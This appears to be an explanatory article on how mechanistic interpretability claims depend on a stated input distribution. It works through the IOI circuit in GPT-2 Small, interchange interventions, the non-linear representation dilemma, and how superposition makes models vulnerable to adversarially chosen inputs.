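# Mechanistic explanations that hold on a stated input distribution

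## What it means for an explanation to hold on some inputs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour and to work out what each part contributes. Their explanations nearly always come from experiments on one sort of input, such as sentences with a particular structure, and may be false on other inputs. A conditional mechanistic explanation makes that limit explicit. It is a claim that a certain mechanism produces a certain behaviour on a stated set of inputs, or on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, with a stated tolerance for failure.

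### Networks, mechanisms and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input.

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most current language models are transformers, which stack layers of the same design. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. At each position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The head is said to "attend" to the positions with large weights. The perceptron transforms the information at each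 position separately. Heads and perceptrons add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Because the contributions add up, researchers can study them one at a time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, and of the operations on them, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one task. They typically define the task by a collection of prompts, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on them. The choice of prompts therefore restricts the explanation to certain inputs from the start, even when nobody states the restriction.

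### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which occurs twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

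The model's score on each sentence was its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The mean over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They traced the heads backwards from the output, but the computation is easier to follow forwards.

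The computation starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads get the same information indirectly. Previous Token Heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the Induction Heads read it from there. The residual stream at the second "John" now encodes that this name is a repeat and where it appeared before.

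The next steps happen at the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and use the signal there to steer later heads away from "John". Three Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the right name to the output, but they take over that job if an experimenter disables the regular Name Mover Heads.

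All of this concerns a narrow family of sentences. Wang and colleagues built their data from 15 templates, each in two name orders, and filled the gaps with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. The wording varies ("After Mary and John went to...", "Friends Mary and John found..."), but every template follows the same pattern: two names appear together, one appears again as the person who gives or speaks, and the text stops just before the other name. The circuit's performance figures are averages over this distribution, so they don't measure its performance on sentences with three people or sentences in the passive voice.

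### Ablation and interchange interventions

The evidence that these heads do what the explanation claims comes from changing activations and measuring the effect. The simplest change is ablation, which overwrites a component's output with something uninformative. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, since later components may depend on the usual average output, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They used an average output instead, so the ablation also depends on a choice of input distribution. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the average keeps information about the grammar but not about a repeated name. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept both, because a name repeats in every one.

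Ablating every head outside the circuit tests whether the circuit suffices. With those heads ablated, the mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Such a figure measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes on stated inputs, according to a stated metric.

An interchange intervention is a more specific test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. The experimenter runs the network on a base input while holding some internal variables at the values they take on a different input, called the source. Suppose the base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". On the source, the S-Inhibition Heads carry a signal against "Mary". If the explanation is right, copying their outputs into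 the base run should make the Name Mover Heads avoid "Mary" and copy "John", even though the correct completion of the base sentence is still "Mary".

When Wang and colleagues made this swap across many sentences, the mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. They also split the signal into two components, one encoding where the repeated name first appeared and the other encoding which name it is. Inverting only the position gave a mean logit difference of −0.99 and inverting only the name gave 1.77, so position has the stronger effect.

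Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) condenses many such tests into one number, the share in which the network's output agrees with the explanation's prediction:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{network's output under } i = \text{explanation's output under } i\}\big]$$

Here *i* is a single intervention, and *P* is the intervention distribution, the rule the experimenter uses to draw base inputs, source inputs and the internal values to swap. For IOI, the experimenter would draw many pairs of sentences, swap the S-Inhibition outputs each time, and count how often the model picks the name the explanation predicts. A different rule for pairing the sentences could give a different accuracy for the same explanation of the same network.

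Wang and colleagues reported mean logit differences, not this share. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use two-digit addition as a worked example of IIA in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They hypothesize that the model stores a "carry the one" value. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so moving that value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With their best method at its best layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, which they took as only weak evidence that such a value exists.

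### Typical cases and worst cases

The 99.3% and the 87% both support typical-case claims, which concern the average input, or all but a small share of inputs, from a distribution. A worst-case claim concerns every input in a stated set. For IOI the worst-case claim is false, since GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name higher in 0.7% of the sampled sentences. Even if no sample had failed, the 100,000 draws would cover only about a thousandth of the roughly hundred million sentences that the templates, names, places and objects can form. That is enough to estimate an error rate, but not to rule out a pair of names on which the model always goes wrong.

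The 87% figure compares the circuit's mean with the model's mean, so a circuit that overshot on half the sentences and undershot on the other half could score just as well. Geiger and colleagues' general measure of fit leaves the choice of summary open. An expected value describes the typical case, while a maximum, which Beckers and colleagues had proposed in 2019, describes the worst case.

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole class. But when the researchers picked heads one by one to make the two behave differently, the gap in logit difference reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The same kind of search can be run over inputs instead of sets of heads. An input found by searching for a failure,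 rather than drawn at random, is an adversarially chosen input.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

An explanation fails when it misdescribes how the model got its answer, whether or not the answer is right. This is easy to confuse with the model giving a wrong answer, because both can lead to a poor score on the same prompts.

An explanation can do well on inputs where the model fails, such as sentences that repeat both names. Wang and colleagues knew that the model relies on detecting a repeated name, so they wrote passages with an extra sentence in the middle. In one, John and Mary go to the store, the extra sentence says "Mary had a good day", and then John hands over a bottle of milk. The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of these passages. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.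 The explanation did rather well here because the researchers had used it to find inputs where the model was likely to fail.

In the other 77% of cases, the model still ranked the right name first. The three-step procedure doesn't predict this, because it removes both names and has none left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later tested this discrepancy separately in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, but said this was beyond their analysis. Their claim was about the original templates, and it still holds on those.

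Researchers sometimes exclude the model's mistakes from their tests. When Mueller and colleagues tested internal variables, they discarded every example where the model got the base or source input wrong. This is a reasonable way to study how a model succeeds, but the resulting claim covers only inputs that the model gets right.

### Patterns without a mechanism

Pattern-based analysis predicts or describes a model from regularities in recorded inputs, outputs or activations, without establishing what produces them. For example, on IOI sentences the Name Mover Heads place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. An observer could predict the model's answer fairly well from these weights, but the weights don't show whether the model needs those three heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit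 difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

This is why *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses and reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They define explanatory faithfulness relative to a data distribution *D*, so a claim about internal steps, like a claim about outputs, must state the inputs it covers.

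### When one kind of input stands in for the task

In practice, people tend to leave out the condition on inputs. Researchers find a circuit on a set of prompts that represent a task, and readers assume the circuit is how the model does that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the form of the prompts but not the task, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or making it passive. They found a circuit for each variant separately, in up to three models, and checked whether each circuit also worked on the other variant's prompts.

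Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that carried over in both directions. In 86 pairs, one circuit carried over and the other did not, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. In 7 pairs, neither circuit carried over. For IOI, circuits carried over in both directions in 3 of 21 pairs, a smaller share than overall.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that circuits depend on the template. It compares the circuits behind 1,000 individual prompts for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, and they fall into two clear groups by template. By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that carries over to other templates and to natural sentences. The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on one template and stayed between 81% and 88% when that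 template was altered in various ways, except when an adverb was placed before the verb that the model had to predict. A claim about this circuit can reasonably cover far more sentences than the IOI claim does, as long as it excludes sentences with an adverb in that position.

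## How the condition is written into an explanation

An exclusion such as "no adverb before the verb" is only one part of a conditional claim. To check the claim, a reader also needs to know what the experimenter changed inside the network, how close a match counts as a success, and how many failures the claim allows.

### The general form

A complete claim has nine parts. It names a network *M*, a behaviour, and a proposed mechanism *H*, written as a small algorithm with its own intermediate variables. A map τ links the two by stating which activations correspond to which variable. The input distribution *D* and the intervention distribution *P* settle which tests to run. A measure of disagreement *d* compares the network's result with the algorithm's, and the tolerance δ is the largest disagreement that still counts as a match. The failure rate ε is the largest share of tests that may miss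 by more than δ. The claim is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; i \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, d\big(\tau(M_i(x)),\; H_{\tau(i)}(x)\big) > \delta \,\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Suppose we draw an input *x* and an intervention *i*, run the network on *x* with that intervention, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. We then run the algorithm on *x* with the matching change, τ(*i*). The probability that the two results differ by more than δ is at most ε.

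This is a special case of a definition by Geiger and colleagues, which requires a map, a distance, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic that combines the distances into one number, and a cutoff. They treat feeding in an input as an intervention, so a single distribution replaces both *D* and *P*. Here the statistic is the share of tests whose distance exceeds δ, and the cutoff is ε.

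Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also fits the form. Let *d* be 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ, and set δ to 0. The failure rate is then 1 minus the IIA, so the 65% that Mueller and colleagues measured for the "carry the one" variable corresponds to a failure rate of 35%. The choice of *P* matters because the test can't detect a wrong intermediate step if the source input is always the same as the base input. In that case the swap changes nothing and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

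ε is a share of tests, and each test pairs an input with an intervention. A failure rate of 1% could mean that every intervention fails on 1% of inputs, or that 1% of interventions fail on every input. Narrowing *D* could remove the failures only in the first case.

### The parts of the IOI claim

For the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, and their test of whether the circuit suffices, the parts are as follows.

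| Part | IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Network *M* | GPT-2 Small |
| Behaviour | Scoring the indirect object above the subject as the next word |
| Mechanism *H* | List the names, remove any that repeat, output the one left |
| Map τ | Assigns 26 attention heads, at particular word positions, to the steps of *H* |
| Input distribution *D* | 15 templates with random names, places and objects |
| Intervention distribution *P* | One fixed ablation: every head outside the circuit gets its average output over three-name sentences from the same template |
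| Disagreement *d* | Gap in logit difference between the circuit and the full model |
| Tolerance δ | None given |
| Failure rate ε | None given |

The map covers only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the perceptrons running normally. In early checks, the model still did the task well when they disabled any one perceptron except the first, but it failed when they disabled all the perceptrons after the first. The explanation therefore assumes working perceptrons without describing what they contribute.

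The last two rows are blank because Wang and colleagues compared averages. To fill them in, a researcher would compute the gap for each sentence separately and pick a tolerance. One logit would be a natural choice, since it changes the odds between the two names by a factor of about 2.7. The share of sentences with a larger gap would then estimate the failure rate ε, which is not the same as the model's own 0.7% error rate.

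### On average, almost always, always

A claim can bound the average disagreement, the share of cases where the disagreement exceeds δ, or the disagreement on every input in a set. A toy example from Geiger and colleagues shows how different these bounds are. The full computation adds two whole numbers and rounds the sum down to a multiple of ten. The simplified explanation rounds each number down before adding. Both give 70 for 30 + 47, but for 17 + 25 the full computation gives 40 and the explanation gives 30.

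The disagreement is 10 for the 45% of pairs whose last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 for all the others. The average disagreement is therefore 4.5, though no pair has that value. The probability of missing by more than 5 is 0.45, and the maximum disagreement is 10. If the condition also requires the last digits to sum to nine or less, the explanation is exact for every pair that meets it.

A bound for every input in a set implies the other two, whatever distribution the inputs in that set follow. In the other direction, much less follows. An average gives a bound on the share of large misses through Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative:

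$$\Pr[d \ge \delta] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\delta}$$

If the average disagreement is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of inputs can have a disagreement of 0.1 or more. No tighter bound follows from the average alone, since a disagreement of exactly 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest averages 0.01. The limit is 2% for disagreements of 0.5 or more, and 50% for disagreements of 0.02 or more.

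The inequality requires the mean of the absolute gaps, so it does not apply to the IOI circuit's shortfall of 0.46 in mean logit difference. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in that shortfall, so the mean absolute gap could be much larger.

A guarantee that *d* is small on almost all inputs limits its average only if *d* also has an upper bound. If *d* exceeds δ on at most a fraction ε of inputs and never exceeds *B*, its average is at most δ + ε*B*. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and *B* = 1, this limit is 0.11. Differences in logits have no obvious upper bound, so 1% of the inputs could account for most of the average.

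An average or a small failure rate does not normally support a claim about every input. The exception is when the set of inputs is finite and the failure rate is too low for even one input to fail. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, a failure rate below 0.1% means that none fail. For the roughly hundred million IOI sentences, the rate would have to be below one in a hundred million. A worst-case claim over a continuous set of inputs needs a proof, because checking individual cases is never enough by itself.

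### From one prompt to all text

The narrowest scope is a single prompt. Each attribution graph that Anthropic published in 2025, for example, traces how a model's internal features contribute to its output on one text. Here *D* puts all its probability on that text, so the failure rate can only reflect differences between interventions. It doesn't measure whether the graph also describes other prompts.

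A template widens the scope to every way of filling its gaps, and the IOI claim covers 15 templates. A rule can define a region that includes inputs from different templates, such as "sums whose last digits add up to nine or less". Anyone can then tell whether a new input falls under the rule before testing the explanation on it. "The inputs on which the explanation works" doesn't allow this, and would make any explanation true. Researchers can also look for a suitable region in the data.

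The widest scope is a whole data distribution, such as ordinary web text. A claim about all text isn't necessarily stronger than a claim about one template, because the failures can be concentrated in one kind of input. If that kind makes up a share α of *D*, the failure rate on it can be as high as ε/α. With ε at 1%, an explanation can fail half the time on sentences that make up 2% of the text, and every time on sentences that make up less than 1%. Sentences in the IOI pattern are surely rarer than that, so a claim about web text with a 1% failure rate wouldn't establish how the model handles them, and the IOI claim doesn't establish how it handles the rest of the web.

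### Several mechanisms, each on its own inputs

When an explanation has an IIA of 70%, it might be right about most inputs, or it might misdescribe the network on every input and still predict many outputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, try to resolve this ambiguity by letting the explanation change with the input. Earlier researchers had searched for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation made no errors, so a single failed intervention was enough to rule it out. Pîslar and colleagues allow a chosen error rate and several mechanisms at once.

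The paper's main example is a copy of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, written as X + Y + Z. The model solves all 1,000 possible problems. The paper gives seven candidate mechanisms, each with one intermediate variable, which is one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

To look for each variable in each layer, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations so that a limited number of the new coordinates (up to 256 here) carry the variable. The experimenter then copies only those coordinates from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If they carry X + Y, copying them from 3 + 5 + 7 into 4 + 2 + 8 replaces 6 with 8, and the answer should change from 14 to 16.

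Through layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate. At layer 11, only the total fitted. In the layers between, the other candidates all fitted partially. Among the sums of two numbers, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not yet Z, when it processes Y. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but this is uninformative because a mechanism whose only variable is the final answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

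A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own mechanism. The variables of that mechanism are active on the group and blank elsewhere. In one illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds everything at once when X is larger. The "strength" of a combined model is the share of inputs that get a non-trivial mechanism:

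$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs given the trivial model}}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

An explanation that assigns the trivial model to every input has perfect faithfulness and zero strength. If it instead assigns the same non-trivial mechanism to every input, its strength is 1 and its faithfulness is that of the mechanism.

To find good groups, they tested each mechanism on every pair of inputs, with each input in the pair serving once as the base and once as the source. A pair scored 1 if the mechanism predicted both results, 0.5 if it predicted one, and 0 if it predicted neither. A group's faithfulness is the average score of its pairs. For each mechanism, a greedy algorithm adds the best-connected inputs until one more would push the average below a chosen threshold. It keeps the mechanism with the largest group, removes that group's inputs, and repeats the process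 on the rest. It assigns the trivial model to inputs that fit no group.

At layer 7, where the network is partway through the addition, combined models covered more problems than the mechanisms they were built from when the faithfulness threshold was 0.9 or more. At a threshold of 0.8, this advantage disappeared.

Results were similar on a second task, in which another copy of GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". At layer 10, with no errors allowed, the candidate explanations that tracked X alone or X after its own negation each covered at most half of the expressions, while a combination of the two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its parts covered less than half. When the threshold dropped to 0.8, every candidate covered all 64 expressions, so coverage could no longer distinguish them.

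Because the experimenters tried every pair, a group with perfect faithfulness supports the worst-case claim that no swap between two of its members fails. But the score excludes swaps between inputs from different groups, so narrowing *D* also narrows *P*. The groups are also lists of inputs, chosen using the same results that are then used to score them. That is acceptable for 64 or 1,000 inputs, but for a hundred million sentences, someone would have to find a rule that describes each group and test it on new members.

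### A map that fits anything

Distributed alignment search can only rotate activations, but the general form allows much more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom can make a claim trivial. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under five assumptions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

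Sutter and colleagues use reversible maps that convert a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, with some reserved for each variable in the algorithm. An intervention replaces the values of the reserved coordinates and converts the result back into activations. They call their interventions "input-restricted", which means that the replacement values must come from running the network on some real input, possibly with other interventions already in place. The term does not mean that the theorem covers only some inputs.

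The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes it the clear winner.
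- The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can arise in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can make any two patterns differ in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole pattern, and anything the algorithm has computed so far can be recovered from it.

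Swapping one coordinate produces a mixture in which that coordinate identifies the source run and the others identify the base run. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. If no unswapped run produces this mixture, the map can convert it back into any activations. By the third assumption, some setting of the activations produces the required answer. Because the network is continuous, the uncountably many settings very close to it also produce that answer. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can be assigned its own setting, and the network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

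In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so a perfect IIA is no evidence about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues compare the map to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. It also shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

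### Fitting maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks. In their most informative experiment, they trained small networks to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. They trained some networks to work out the two "and" terms and then join them, and others to work out "A or C" first and then combine that with B. They therefore knew in advance which method each network used.

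With a linear map, the test at the second layer correctly identified the method the network had been trained to use. That method fitted almost perfectly, while the alternative reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With a non-linear map, both methods fitted almost perfectly, so the test could no longer identify which one the network used.

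They also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task. The algorithm's one variable was whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were random. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

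Real maps have limits. In a task about whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stored a copy of the first vector, even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. The researchers also repeated the IOI experiment on five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model and failed to find a good map for one of them.

### What restores the content

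The obvious remedy is to restrict the map before running the test, usually to linear maps. The IOI results give this some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, whereas the largest non-linear map scored near 100% from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. Linear maps would also miss information stored non-linearly, which networks may contain. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, which is the dilemma in their title.

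A condition on the inputs can partly serve the same purpose. The main IOI experiment used different sentences to fit and test the map, but the sentences shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names thus distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, which testing on new sentences had failed to do. It would not necessarily distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task, so a claim that one of them is the right one also needs a comparison with alternatives under the same kind of map.

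Narrowing *D* without such a test makes the problem worse, because the map then has fewer inputs to fit. The logic task of Pîslar and colleagues has 64 inputs, and each layer has 15 × 768 = 11,520 activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear map can usually separate the inputs into any two groups, so linearity is a weak restriction. The network must still respond correctly to the swaps, and some of their candidates fit worse than others. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the 88% coverage the map could achieve without a trained mechanism.

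## Why a mechanism can hold almost always and fail on a chosen input

A claim can meet its stated failure rate under *D* and still fail on an input that someone finds within seconds. Random sampling finds failures only as often as they occur under *D*, whereas a person can search for them directly. The difference in how often the two methods find failures can be very large when the mechanism's output also depends on many small contributions that the explanation leaves out.

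### Ten thousand small disturbances

Suppose a unit in a network detects some property of the input. It receives a signal of +5 when the property is present and −5 when it is absent, along with 10,000 unrelated terms that are each either +0.01 or −0.01. It outputs "present" if the sum of these inputs is above zero. According to the explanation, the output depends only on the signal. Under *D*, the unrelated terms are independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

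Each term has a variance of 0.01² = 0.0001. The variances of independent terms add up, so the whole disturbance *S* has a variance of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. To overturn the signal, *S* would have to reach five standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that can happen. For independent terms with mean zero, where term *i* always stays within an interval of length *cᵢ*,

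$$\Pr\big[\,|S| \ge t\,\big] \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right)$$

Each interval here runs from −0.01 to +0.01, so *cᵢ* is 0.02 and the squares sum to 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4. With *t* = 5, the bound is 2*e*^(−12.5), or about 0.0000075, less than 1 in 100,000. The true probability is lower, about 1 in 1.7 million. Half of those large disturbances are harmless because they are in the same direction as the signal.

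If all the terms have the same sign, the disturbance is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, which is twenty times the signal, but a much smaller disturbance is enough to cause a failure. In a balanced input with the property present, there are 5,000 terms of each sign and *S* is 0. Flipping one term from +0.01 to −0.01 lowers the total by 0.02, so after 5/0.02 = 250 flips, or 2.5% of the terms, the signal is canceled and the unit no longer outputs "present". For about 95% of inputs, *S* lies between −2 and 2, and between 150 and 350 flips are enough.

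Flipping 250 terms at random would typically change the total by only 0.02 × √250, or about 0.3, because some flips would raise it and others would lower it. The typical size of a random sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, while a sum whose terms all have the same sign grows in proportion to the number of terms. With 10,000 terms, the worst case is 100 times the standard deviation.

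The low failure rate also depends heavily on the terms being independent. Suppose the terms came in 100 blocks of 100, and all the terms in a block always had the same sign. Each term would have the same distribution as before, but the disturbance would now be a sum of 100 values of +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 10 and the same worst case of 100. The unit would give the wrong answer about 31% of the time.

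Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show why image classifiers fail on slightly altered images. If every pixel changes slightly in the direction its weight favours, the effects add up. Their experiments on trained networks confirmed that random and chosen changes have different effects. A network that misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits misread 89.4% of digits altered in this way, though people could still read them easily. Adding random noise during training left the error rate on altered digits at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on the altered digits reduced it to 17.9%.

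### Interference between features

Inside a network, the small disturbances can come from other features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. At most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so if a network stores 100 features there, some of them must overlap. Reading feature *j* from the activations *h* then gives

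$$v_j \cdot h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where *aᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *vᵢ* is its direction, with length 1. The sum on the right is the interference.

Suppose every overlap is 0.1 in size. On typical inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. If three other features are fully active, it is at most 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it. If an attacker fully activates thirty features with positive overlaps, the interference is 3. An attacker can also activate many features weakly. A hundred such features at a strength of 0.1 together contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as feature *j* itself at full strength.

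Networks may also compute with features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that checks, for every pair among *m* yes-or-no features, whether both are on. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, with output max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. In the paper's design, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and outputs the number that are on minus one, or zero if none are on. To check a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both features. When few other features are on, nearly all of these neurons output 1 if both features in the pair are on and 0 if only one is.

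This works only for sparse inputs. A neuron that takes 20 features as input outputs 1 when two of them are on, but 19 when all of them are. Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that at most *s* features are on at once. For a fixed *s*, they prove that a single layer with far fewer neurons than pairs can keep the worst-case error over these inputs below a chosen limit for every pair.

The guarantee for deep networks is weaker. Errors could grow from one layer to the next, so the construction includes extra layers that shrink them. The theorem covers "all but a negligible fraction" of the inputs for which every intermediate step is also sparse. A search could still find one of the exceptions.

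These networks are theoretical constructions. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights contains the same information about pairs, so training might well use it. But the features in their analysis take only two values, and they consider it an open question whether a significant share of features in real networks are sparse.

### Evidence from trained networks

Experiments on small trained models link superposition to adversarial failures more directly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that their models became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability each affect the other, using models trained to compress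 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and the damage from attacks. Training on adversarial inputs reduced superposition, and the robust models they examined had about half the average interference between features of ordinary ones.

The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also suggest informally that ordinary training leaves the weakness in place because it reduces average interference over the training data, while training on attacks reduces the largest interference an attacker can cause.

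In ResNet18, a classifier of photographs, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training on attacks reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in such a network directly. The versions trained on attacks did seem to have less of it. The evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the activations from a small number of features, which was more accurate for the robust versions. This measure is indirect, although they could think of no other cause for the improvement. Attacked images also activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last group of layers, against 126 for clean images, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features.

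If interference causes the failures, its geometry should predict which changes succeed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the right answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. In a linear network that first compresses the input with a matrix *Wₑ* and then compares the result with a direction *w* for each class, the most efficient change of a given length from class *j* to class *k* is

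$$\text{change} \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost exactly this direction. Their cosine similarity to it averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random directions averaged 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition was unnecessary, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

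Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs and forced superposition by narrowing the layer before the output. CIFAR-10, one of their image sets, has ten classes. An attack that makes the network mistake a truck for a car also shifts the scores of the other eight, and the overlaps between class directions should predict those shifts. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions cannot be the only weakness. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not necessary.

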